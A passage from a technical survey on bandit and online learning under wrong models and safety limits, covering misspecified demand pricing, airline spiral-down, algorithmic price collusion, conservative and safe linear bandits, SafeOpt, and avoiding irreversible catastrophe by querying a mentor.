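$$\frac{\lambda(p)\,|\lambda''(p)|}{2\,\lambda'(p)^2} < 1$$

at every allowed price. This last condition prevents the line from overshooting so far that the prices never converge. Exponential curves always satisfy it, and logit curves do if fewer than three quarters of customers would buy at every allowed price. The lasting loss in the general error bounds doesn't arise here because the line's error shrinks near the current price as δ gets smaller.

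In simulations with 500 demand curves of each kind, the seller earned between 80% and 97% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 rounds when the true curve was exponential or logit. When it was linear, the seller earned between 87% and 95%. The lowest figure occurred when sales were noisy and price variations were small, which makes the slope hard to estimate.

Besbes and Zeevi attribute these results to two features of the method. One is that the model is flexible enough, because the seller estimates both an intercept and a slope. Suppose the seller instead fixes the intercept at 1, its true value when demand is e^(−0.5p), and estimates only the slope. The price then settles at about 1.39, where half of all customers buy, and the seller permanently loses about 6% of revenue. With other demand curves or other fixed intercepts, the price may oscillate forever, much as it does for the Thompson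 sampling seller who fixes the slope and chooses between two intercepts.

The other feature is that the data come from prices near the current best guess. If the seller instead ran all its tests at prices of 1 and 5, the best price according to the line through those two points would be about 2.81, however many customers it tested. Charging that price also loses about 6% of revenue. Varying the price helps only if the model fitted to the results correctly shows whether a higher or lower price would raise revenue.

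Old data can cause the same problem. In one simulation with the demand curve e^(−0.5p), Besbes and Zeevi started the seller at a price of 4.5 and fitted the line to all past sales. After 10,000 rounds, the most common price was about 2.75. Prices varied less between runs than when the seller used only recent data, but they clustered around the wrong value because early sales at high prices kept influencing the line. A seller who fitted the line only to sales from the latest stage ended up near 2 wherever it started.

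These guarantees apply to a single seller with one product and stable demand, and they assume that the seller observes the demand it is trying to model. An airline may not, because its booking records depend on which tickets were on sale.

### Airline bookings that spiral down

Airlines often sell seats on the same flight at a discount fare and a full fare, and limit the number of discount seats so that some remain for people who will pay more. To set the limit, they estimate full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows how this method can fail.

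Suppose a plane has 100 seats, and 90 people want to fly. All of them would pay the full fare of 300 dollars, but they take the 100-dollar discount while it lasts. The airline reserves 60 seats for full-fare passengers and offers the other 40 at a discount. The first 40 customers take those, and the remaining 50 pay full fare. The airline records full-fare demand of 50, so it reserves only 50 seats on the next flight. Now 50 people get the discount and 40 pay full fare.

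Every flight sells ten fewer full-fare tickets than the one before, and the sixth sells none. By then, revenue has fallen from 19,000 dollars per flight to 9,000, although the customers haven't changed. With no discount seats, the airline would have earned 27,000 dollars per flight. The airline wrongly treats full-fare sales as a fixed feature of the market, when they depend on how many discount seats it offers.

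At the bottom of the spiral, the records match the model's prediction of no full-fare sales. The airline has reached a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and more flights under the same policy won't reveal the error. Offering fewer discount seats on some flights could reveal it. The example is extreme because every customer would pay full fare, and the effect is not always harmful. Besbes and Zeevi note that Cooper and his co-authors found special cases in which the airline's decisions end up optimal despite the wrong model.

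### Leaving rivals out of the model

A seller's sales also depend on its competitors' prices, and a model that leaves those prices out can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both charge 4, each earns 32 and neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*. If both charge 6, each earns 36, but either could earn more by undercutting the other.

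A seller loses two sales if it raises its price by a dollar while its rival's price stays the same, but only one if both raise their prices by a dollar. A seller that sees only joint changes and leaves the rival out of its model will conclude that it makes 12 − p sales at price p, and it will charge $6.

If both sellers' price changes are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, each will estimate that raising its price by a dollar reduces its sales by 2 − ρ. Prices then settle at 12/(3 − ρ), which is 4 when the changes are independent and 4.8 when ρ is 0.5. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) likewise finds that when sellers ignore rivals' prices, correlated price experiments bias what they learn, and that this bias can move the market away from the Nash equilibrium.

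High prices can also arise when sellers don't fit a demand curve. Suppose two sellers choose between prices of 4 and 6 with identical UCB rules, and revenue has no noise. They start the same way, so they make the same choice in every round. Each observes revenue of 32 when it charges 4 and 36 when it charges 6, and both settle on 6. Neither observes that it would earn 40 by charging 4 while the other charges 6.

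According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that when sellers price this way and the noise in rewards is small enough, their price experiments eventually become correlated and prices end up above the competitive level. The sellers don't communicate or threaten to punish each other. Each uses a rule designed for a fixed reward per action, but its reward depends on what the other seller is learning.

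How often this happens depends on whether the sellers' choices stay synchronised. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that sellers using the same deterministic bandit rule always end up at the high price, but that they never do in the long run under a broad class of randomised rules, including ε-greedy with a constant ε. Noisy demand should also disrupt synchronisation, yet *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) observes that most theoretical work on the subject assumes a payoff table with no noise. Results from such models may therefore overstate the danger in real markets, where sellers also use different algorithms and change their prices at different times.

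*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) argues that independent experiments don't ensure competitive prices. In its model, sellers first vary their prices independently, then fit demand curves that leave out their rivals and charge the prices that would be optimal if those curves were right. Their prices still become correlated because of how the sellers update them.

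The two-seller example suggests how this can happen. Suppose both sellers test prices that average 3. Each then estimates its sales as 15 − 2p and raises its price to 3.75. Because both prices rose together, sellers that fit their next curves to all past data will underestimate how sensitive demand is to price and raise their prices again. The same paper cites two other studies from 2026 in which independent price changes lead to the Nash equilibrium, and prices stay high only if the sellers' experiments are correlated or they imitate each other's prices. The studies may therefore disagree because their sellers experiment differently and use different past data.

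Sellers may benefit from the mistake. Firms that ignore their competitors may reach a better equilibrium than firms with the correct model, according to a 2009 finding by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt that Besbes and Zeevi report. In the example, each seller earns 36 instead of 32, and its customers pay 50% more. Because the error raises revenue, neither seller has much reason to look for it.

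Better feedback can remove the error. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes a study of sellers that used a simple learning rule. They reached competitive prices when they observed what every price would have earned in each round, and higher prices when they observed only what their own price earned. A seller that records its rival's prices can estimate much of what other prices would have earned, unless the two sellers' prices always move together.

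The survey also discusses a way to audit a single seller without proving that it coordinated with anyone. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. A seller who keeps charging 6 against a rival's 6 fails the audit, because charging 4 would have earned 40 instead of 36. But an auditor who doesn't know the seller's costs can miss high prices. If each unit cost 3 to supply, 6 would be the competitive price, so a seller with no costs could charge 6 and still pass by appearing to have a unit cost of 3.

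## Exploring under a performance floor or a safety limit

A seller can lose money for as long as it uses a wrong demand model, and even with a correct model it loses some while it learns. An operator can cap these losses directly by restricting the learning rule, with a floor on total reward or a limit that every action must satisfy.

### A floor on total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a manager who wants to try new content on a company's website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. Their rule must satisfy

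$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t$$

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline and α is the share of it that the operator is willing to lose.

The system meets this condition by building up slack before it explores. Suppose the baseline is message A, which 5% of visitors accept, and α is 0.1. The floor is then 0.045 acceptances per visitor, and each visitor who sees A adds 0.005 to the slack. An untested message might get no acceptances, so each showing of it could use up 0.045. The system must therefore show A nine times before each showing of the new message, which limits the new message to at most one visitor in ten.

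The share rises as evidence comes in. If the data show with high probability that the new message's rate is at least λ, the permitted share is

$$\frac{\alpha\mu_0}{\mu_0-\lambda}$$

With λ at 2%, one visitor in six can see the new message. With λ at 4.5%, everyone can.

Conservative UCB, a rule from Wu and colleagues, first finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound. It then calculates a lower bound on what the total reward would be after taking that action. If the lower bound stays above the floor, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline action.

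Collecting enough evidence can take a long time. Conservative UCB's margins allow for noise with a standard deviation of 1, about four times that of a yes-or-no response with a 6% rate. With a 5% chance of failure, the lower bound for message B stays at zero for about its first 18,000 showings, so the service shows B to only one in ten visitors for about 180,000 visitors. If B's true rate is 6%, the service gives up about 1,620 acceptances in that time by showing A to the other 162,000. Margins fitted to yes-or-no rewards would shorten the wait considerably.

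A simpler plan is to use only the baseline until the slack covers the largest loss that ordinary UCB could cause. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply regret by 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term of order K/(αμ₀) times a logarithm of the horizon, where K is the number of alternatives. With four alternatives, a baseline reward μ₀ of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a million rounds, and with constants and logarithms left out, regret is 2,000 for ordinary UCB, 40,000 for the simpler plan and 2,080 for Conservative UCB.

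No rule can avoid a penalty of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the floor applies only to the final total. Halving α therefore doubles this penalty. The penalty is much smaller when the baseline is close to the best action, because the rounds that rebuild the slack then lose very little reward.

### When the floor stops mattering

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to linear models with context. Its rule takes the action that linear UCB recommends only if total reward would stay above the floor under the worst weights in the confidence set. The added regret is a constant that doesn't grow with the horizon.

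This is because slack eventually grows faster than uncertainty. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, α is 0.1, and the uncertainty about what m exploratory rounds have earned is 2√m. Each round that earns as much as the baseline then adds 0.05 to the slack. After 400 exploratory rounds, the uncertainty is 40, but those rounds have added only 20 to the slack. This is the largest shortfall, and the system needs 400 baseline rounds to cover it. After 1,600 exploratory rounds, the uncertainty and the slack from those rounds are both 80, and from then on the exploratory rounds supply enough slack by themselves.

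In simulations with 100 actions and four features, the baseline was the tenth-best action. Kazerouni and colleagues' rule never fell below the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, while ordinary linear UCB was below it in a significant share of them, especially when α was small. Over 40,000 rounds, the average regret of the two rules converged. The rule needs correct bounds on the noise and on the size of the unknown weights. It doesn't need the baseline's reward in advance, though having to learn it makes the constant larger.

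A percentage floor doesn't by itself make a system learn. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out that it still allows regret of order αT, since a service could stay at 90% of the baseline forever without breaking it. A stricter operator might cap the total loss against the baseline at a fixed amount, such as 25 acceptances, however long the service runs. That cap allows only about 500 showings of a message that gets no acceptances in place of A, so there is always some chance that the service gives up on a better message after a bad start. If the baseline always takes the same action, such a cap generally makes worst-case regret linear. *Prudent-Banker* addresses this by requiring a baseline that already tries every action with some probability, so that following it also produces data on the alternatives.

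It also matters whether the floor applies to expected or actual reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires actual reward to stay above the floor, and assumes for simplicity that the baseline earns the same known amount every time. Our baseline, message A, earns a varying amount. If 1,000 visitors all see A, the expected number of acceptances is 50 and the floor is 45, but the actual number falls below 45 about one time in five. With a baseline that noisy, no rule can guarantee a floor on actual reward from the first day.

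### A limit on every action

A floor on total performance lets good rounds make up for bad ones. Some limits, such as limits on power grid load or drug dose, have to hold in every round. The system then needs to know which actions are safe before it takes them, and it can learn this only from actions it already knows are safe.

Suppose a side effect increases in proportion to the dose, at an unknown rate of at most 1 per unit, and must not exceed 2. Any dose up to 2 is then safe. Tests at these doses might put the rate between 0.15 and 0.35, so doses up to 5.7 are also safe. If more tests narrow the range to between 0.23 and 0.27, the highest dose known to be safe rises to 7.4. The true rate is 0.25, so the system approaches the true limit of 8 from below.

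Safe linear bandits do this with many features. An action x is in the safe set if

$$x^{\top}\hat{\mu} + \beta\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x} \le C$$

where μ̂ is the estimate of the unknown weights in the limit, C is the limit itself, and β sets the width of the margin. The square root is the same measure of uncertainty that linear UCB adds to an action's predicted reward. Here it counts against the action. The system therefore judges rewards optimistically and dangers pessimistically.

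*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gives an algorithm that begins by choosing at random among actions that are certain to be safe. How long this period lasts depends on the *safety gap*, which is how far below the limit the best safe action falls. If the best safe dose causes a side effect of 1.5 and the limit is 2, moderately accurate estimates are enough to show that the dose is safe. The random period then needs only about log T rounds, and total regret is of order √T, as it would be without the limit. However, the operator has to know a lower bound on the gap.

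If the best action lies exactly on the limit, or the operator doesn't know the gap, Amani and colleagues can prove only a bound of order T^(2/3) on the total loss. After N random rounds, the estimates are off by about 1/√N, so the system stays about that far inside the limit and loses about that much in every later round. The total loss is roughly N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), and that minimum is also of order T^(2/3). They left open whether another rule could do better.

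Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, found that √T regret is possible in a related setting even when the best action lies on the limit. After each action, their system observes the reward and a noisy measurement of the limited quantity. Its safe set is too small at first and may leave out the best action, so they make the random draws of Thompson sampling wider than usual. Some draws then overstate the reward enough to make up for the missing actions, and the system keeps exploring towards the edge of its safe set. Regret has the same order as that of linear Thompson sampling without the limit, d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, but the constant is larger when the limit is tight. If actions and weights have length at most 1 and the limit is 0.5, the draws are five times as wide as usual.

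The limit may also be a minimum reward in every round. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) sets the minimum somewhat below the reward of a baseline action, which leaves room to explore near that action. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) mixes the baseline action with a small random change and calculates how large the change may be. With α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and weights of length at most 1, the random part can be about 3% of the mixture.

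This works for prices and doses, where a small change has a small effect, but not for two unrelated messages, because showing A reveals nothing about B. If every message must reach 4.75%, the service can't show B, however good it is, without other evidence about it, such as a check on recorded data.

### Growing a safe set without a linear model

SafeOpt, a method that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the linear model with a kernel model, which assumes that similar actions have similar effects. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe how such methods proceed:

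1. Start with a set of actions that the operator knows to be safe.
2. Estimate a plausible range for the reward and for the limited quantity at every action.
3. Within the safe set, find the actions that might be best and those whose results might add new actions to the set.
4. Take whichever of these has the most uncertain outcome, and update the ranges and the safe set.

Suppose a health service sends two reminders a week, and 1% of its users unsubscribe each month. It wants to send more but must keep the rate at or below 2%. In the simplest version of the method, the service assumes that each extra weekly reminder raises the rate by at most half a percentage point (a smoothness bound). Four reminders a week are then safe. If the rate at four turns out to be 1.4%, the remaining 0.6 points allow 1.2 more reminders, so an average of 5.2 a week is also safe.

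Measurement error slows this down. Measuring a rate of 1.4% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 13,000 users. The service must then allow for a true rate of 1.6%, so it can increase only to 4.8 reminders a week. The steps get smaller as the rate approaches 2%.

The method can miss a better action if unsafe ones lie between it and the starting point. Suppose the service instead chooses the time of day for a reminder. People complain too much about reminders during working hours or at night, but early morning and evening are both acceptable, and early morning works best. If the service starts in the evening, it will never try 7 a.m. Any smoothness bound that showed 7 a.m. to be safe from a test at 9 p.m. would also show 2 a.m. to be safe, because 2 a.m. is closer to 9 p.m. Since 2 a.m. isn't safe, a correct bound can't show that 7 a.m. is. The same problem arises in the other direction,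 where the unsafe working hours lie between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m.

More data can't solve this, so any guarantee applies only to the best action the method can reach from where it starts. If the service had independent evidence about the morning, it could start with one safe time in each region. Safe linear bandits don't have this problem when the possible actions form a single region without holes or dents, because a linear limit then leaves a safe set of the same kind. This relies on the assumption that the effect continues in a straight line, which may be false.

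All of these methods must start from at least one action known to be safe. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, consider machines that may not have one, such as a vehicle that is already moving and can't pause. When no control input is provably safe, their algorithm tries the input that could plausibly do most to keep the machine away from danger, measures the result and updates its model. They prove that, with high probability, it finds a provably safe input before the machine reaches the danger zone. The proof requires frequent measurements, known bounds on smoothness, noise and speed, and the existence of a safe input at every moment. They tested the algorithm in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. A messaging service can usually avoid this problem by sending nothing or asking a person to decide.

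### Average cost and the cost to each person

Most safe linear bandits limit the *expected* cost of an action, and the actual cost to a person can be much higher. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the cost that each person actually incurs. In their model, a larger dose increases both the average side effect and its variability. A dose a is acceptable for a patient if

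$$g(a)\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

where c is the patient's expected side effect at full dose, κ bounds the noise, τ is the limit, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The known function g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose.

For a patient with c = 0.5, κ = 0.3, τ = 0.6 and normal noise, a limit on expected cost permits the full dose, since 0.5 is below 0.6, but the actual side effect will exceed τ 37% of the time. With δ = 1%, Dragazis and Pacchiano's condition permits a dose with g(a) of at most 0.43. The actual chance of exceeding τ is then about 0.12%, below the allowed 1%, because the formula also has to cover noise with heavier tails than the normal.

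A limit on the average over all patients is weaker still. If half the patients have a side effect of 0.1 and the other half have one of 1.0, the average is 0.55, which is within the limit even though half the patients exceed it.

Even a limit on actual cost allows some violations. The limit applies to each patient separately, so with δ = 1%, up to 100 of 10,000 patients can be expected to exceed it. To be 99% sure that none of the 10,000 does, the operator could set δ to one in a million, which lowers g(a) to 0.29.

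Dragazis and Pacchiano compared the two kinds of limit in simulations of 10,000 rounds. Their rule exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every setting of τ. A rule that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds. The second rule was not designed to control actual cost, so the gap reflects the different guarantees more than the quality of either algorithm.

They also used NASA measurements of lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about 100,000 measurements, treated the fitted weights as the truth, and ran their algorithm on the remaining data. This guaranteed that the linear model was correct, so the test doesn't show how the algorithm would perform on a real battery whose temperature didn't follow a linear model. They left tests on clinical doses to future work.

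### What each limit costs in regret

The table assumes that the system's model is right and leaves out logarithms in the last column.

| Limit | What it adds | Order of total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage floor on total reward, no context | about K/(αμ₀), times a logarithm | √T |
| Percentage floor on total reward, linear model | a constant | √T |
| Fixed maximum loss against a baseline with one action | too little exploration | T in the worst case |
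| Limit on each action, with a known safety gap | about log T rounds of random choice | √T |
| Limit on each action, with no gap or an unknown one | about T^(2/3) rounds of random choice | T^(2/3) |
| Limit on each action, with noisy measurements of it | a larger constant | √T |
| Limit on each person's actual cost | a larger constant when τ is small | √T |

T^(2/3) is only an upper bound on regret for Amani and colleagues' rule. Moradipari and colleagues' result suggests that this bound comes from what the system can observe and how it explores, not from per-action limits themselves. A fixed maximum loss, by contrast, rules out the exploration that learning requires.

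The last four rows also leave out the reward that the limit itself rules out, because they measure regret against the best *safe* action. In the example with side effects, if the benefit is proportional to g(a), a patient gets 43% of the benefit of a full dose. The regret doesn't include the missing 57%, or the benefit of a 7 a.m. reminder that SafeOpt can never reach. Dragazis and Pacchiano's bound doesn't depend on δ because a stricter δ lowers the benchmark along with the system's own reward. To find out how much reward a limit rules out, an operator has to compare the best action inside it with the best action overall. With a floor on total reward, the benchmark is the best action overall, so regret includes all the reward lost to the floor.

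### When the model behind the guarantee is wrong

A floor can limit the damage from a wrong model without correcting it. In the earlier reminder example, the service's model assumes that the acceptance rate is proportional to the number of reminders, but in fact 6% of customers accept after one and 5% after two. If one reminder is the baseline and α is 0.1, the floor is 5.4%. Linear UCB always recommends two reminders, and Kazerouni and colleagues' rule follows that recommendation whenever there is enough slack. In the long run, the rule sends two reminders to 60% of customers and one to the rest, which keeps the average acceptance rate at the floor. The service loses 0.6 acceptances per hundred customers indefinitely, compared with one per hundred without the floor. With α at 0.2, the floor is 4.8% and offers no protection, because sending everyone two reminders still yields 5%.

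The floor holds in this example because every exploratory round uses the same action, so the model correctly predicts what those rounds earned. When exploration covers many actions, a wrong model can overestimate the total and let the system fall below the floor unnoticed. Wu and colleagues' version for rewards with no fixed pattern avoids this by counting the reward actually received and checking that the floor would hold even if the next action earned nothing. It needs no model of the alternatives, but it assumes that the baseline earns a fixed, known amount. Its proven bound on the worst-case penalty is also higher, of order K/(αμ₀)² up to logarithmic factors.

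Limits on each action depend much more on the model, because the system has to predict the danger before it acts. Suppose the health service assumes that the rate changes more smoothly than it does. Its users tolerate up to three reminders a week, with a rate of 1.1%, but each further reminder adds two percentage points. The service believes that four a week is safe and moves there directly from two, which raises the rate to 3.1%. Its data from two reminders a week could not have shown this danger. Smaller steps would have revealed the problem sooner, but the guarantee doesn't require them.

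When a system wrongly assumes that effects are linear, more data can make it less safe. Suppose the side effect of a dose x is actually x²/32, so the limit of 2 is still reached at a dose of 8. Tests at a dose of 2 show an effect of 0.125, or about 0.06 per unit. Repeating these tests narrows the system's estimated range for the slope. Once that range lies below 0.2, the system classifies a dose of 10 as safe, although the side effect there is 3.1. As with rewards, a system that picks the best action in its safe set tends to pick actions whose danger the model underestimates.

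A noise bound that is too low weakens the guarantee more gradually. If the system assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 in the side-effect example but the true value is 0.6, the chance of exceeding the limit at the permitted dose is 6.5% instead of at most 1%.

The operator can protect against some of these errors by tightening the limit, for example by keeping predicted side effects below 1.5 when the real limit is 2. That helps only if the model is never off by more than 0.5, which the operator usually can't verify for actions nobody has tried.

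### Conformal limits and missing comparisons

Conformal methods set margins from the errors a model has made, so their guarantees don't require the model to be right. Avery and colleagues build on a 2024 version of SafeOpt, by Zhang and colleagues, that keeps the share of unsafe rounds at or below a chosen rate.

It does this with a running score that sets the safety margin. For a trial of 1,000 rounds with an allowed violation rate of 1% and one natural setting of the update speed, the score starts at 0, rises by about 0.99 after each violation and falls by 0.008 after each safe round. A score of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.67 standard deviations, and a score of 0.99 gives about 2.6. At 1 or above, the margin is infinite and only the starting actions remain, so a second violation soon after the first would restrict the trial to those actions for more than 100 rounds. The rule keeps the total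 at ten violations or fewer even if the smoothness assumption is false, provided that the starting actions are safe and the system learns of each violation right away.

This guarantee is weaker than the one SafeOpt gives when SafeOpt's model is right. The system becomes more cautious only after somebody has exceeded the limit, and its safety margin falls back to zero after a long safe run. Ten violations in 1,000 may be acceptable if a violation is an unwanted message, but not if it is a stroke.

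Avery and colleagues address a further problem, which arises when the limit depends on what the baseline would have achieved. If a patient takes a new blood-pressure drug, the operator can't observe how well the standard drug would have worked for them. The operator can predict this from past patients, but treating the prediction as exact would allow too many violations of the limit.

Their method instead calculates an upper bound on how well the standard drug would have worked. Suppose the model predicts that the standard drug would have lowered a patient's blood pressure by 10 points. In a separate group of past patients, the actual reduction was no more than 6 points above the prediction in 95% of cases, after a small correction for the size of the group, so the upper bound is 16. If the operator accepts a result up to 5 points worse than the standard drug's, the new drug has to lower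 blood pressure by at least 11 points to count as safe, rather than the 5 points required if the prediction alone were used. For some patients, the standard drug would have done better than the bound, so the method lowers the allowed violation rate to compensate.

The past patients must resemble the new ones. If 20% of patients at the first hospital were over 60, compared with 40% at the second, the method gives each older patient from the first hospital a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.75. This corrects for age but not for differences that neither hospital recorded. Avery and colleagues report that the method satisfied its limits in a chemical-reaction simulator, where they could check the missing outcomes, and on the MovieLens collection of film ratings.

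## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The limits in the previous section keep harmful rounds rare, and a system that exceeds a limit can return to its safe actions in the next round. It cannot do so after some mistakes, such as a reminder that leads to a patient's stroke.

Suppose a system has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where every later round earns 1, and the other to a state where every later round earns 0. Trying an action reveals where it leads, but the system can't then leave that state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *Heaven or Hell* problem. Over 1,000 rounds, a system that enters Hell has a regret of 999. If it picks at random, its expected regret is about 500, and a rule that favors one action does worse whenever that action leads to Hell.

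*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the system can stay put. In one environment, one action keeps earning 1 per round, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state that makes linear regret unavoidable. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. UCB1 starts by trying every action once, so it enters the trap in both. No rule can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments, because the system cannot tell which one it is in before it acts.

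### Regret measured after the ruin

Many published regret bounds avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the system can get from any state to any other, or that it returns to its starting state at regular intervals. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game or a simulation.

Other bounds allow traps but define regret so that it omits the loss a trap causes after the episode in which the system enters it. Kosoy describes one such definition, which divides the rounds into episodes and compares the system in each episode with the best policy starting from the state the earlier episodes left it in. Suppose a system enters the trap in the first of 1,000 rounds, and each episode lasts 100 rounds. Its regret is 99 in the first episode and zero in the other nine, because every action in the trap earns zero and no policy could do better. Its total regret is therefore 99,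 compared with 999 under the ordinary definition.

Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret of this kind, over sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. A related standard, *asymptotic optimality*, requires a system to do as well as possible in the long run from wherever it is. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such a system must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the system's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the system to cause.

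### When the chances multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply payoffs across rounds instead of adding them. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. An action's payoff is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is about 37%.

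The system can ask a *mentor*, such as a supervising doctor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and p_t(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there in round t. Regret is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t, a_t)$$

or how much likelier the mentor would have been to get through all T rounds.

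When mistakes cannot be undone, Plaut and colleagues require the *total* added risk to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, so the system has to be more careful in each round of a long run than in each round of a short one. Sublinear regret is too weak because it only requires the average added risk per round to go to zero. A system that adds a risk of 1/√T in each round meets that condition, but over 10,000 rounds the added risk is 1% per round, and the chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake in all of them is practically nil.

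It also has to learn without seeing its payoffs, since in practice one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. What makes learning possible is an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\left|\,p_t(x, m(x)) - p_t(x, m(x'))\,\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, if L is 0.02 per millimetre, using advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray for a 3.1 mm spot changes the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points.

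### Why a few questions are not always enough

A system that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove this with situations drawn uniformly at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into sections, each with its own correct action, so the system learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle.

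With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the system can only guess in those. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. A limited number of questions is enough if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for each combination of yes-or-no answers. The rules "operate if the spot is larger than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c gives yes for a smaller spot and no for a larger one.

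A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that they are random and not too likely to fall in any one narrow range. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. For the rule about spots, this number is infinite because the adversary can always pick a size between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes". Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, works under the same two conditions.

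The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy whose action differs from the mentor's. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. It takes that policy's action if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise queries the mentor. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, while the similarity check keeps each one small. With one feature and a million rounds, the bounds are about 100,000 queries and a total added risk of 1%, leaving out constants and logarithms.

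### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A system that only avoids catastrophe may be useless for anything else. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell adds an ordinary reward and lets each action affect the next state, with no resets. Regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned by following its own path from the same starting state and the total reward the system earned. If the system enters Hell and the mentor would have entered Heaven, regret therefore grows in every later round.

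The proof builds the algorithm in three steps, which the paper calls reductions. The figures below are for one feature, L = 1 and a million rounds, and they omit constants and logarithms.

1. Start with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer after every round, and give it answers only in rounds chosen at random. With about 32,000 questions, or one round in 32, it makes about 32 mistakes.
2. Make it ask whenever a situation is more than 0.001 away from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. Each mistake then adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, for a total of about 3%.
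3. Show that a system with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If the total added risk is at most R, regret over T rounds is at most (T + 1)R, or about 32,000 here.

The last step requires no change to the algorithm. The system never observes rewards or risks, so its guarantee has to hold whichever states turn out to be bad. Its chance of being in any particular set of states can therefore differ only slightly from the mentor's, and so can its reward.

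Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so the system approaches the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Progress is very slow when situations have many features, because the questions have to cover the whole space of situations.

| Features | Order of regret and questions | Questions in a million rounds | Horizon at which 1% of rounds need a question |
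|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

Irreversible mistakes don't cause this slowness. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's regret bound has the same exponent for a similar problem in which every mistake is recoverable. They also say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting from a set of past decisions so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

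### What the mentor has to be like

The system in this result can match its mentor but cannot find a better policy, because it learns only from the mentor's answers. Kosoy's system can outperform its mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, but it requires the advisor to meet two conditions in every state. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take the best long-term action with a probability above some ε. A nurse who picks at random among ten safe doses, one of which is the best, would qualify for any ε below 10%.

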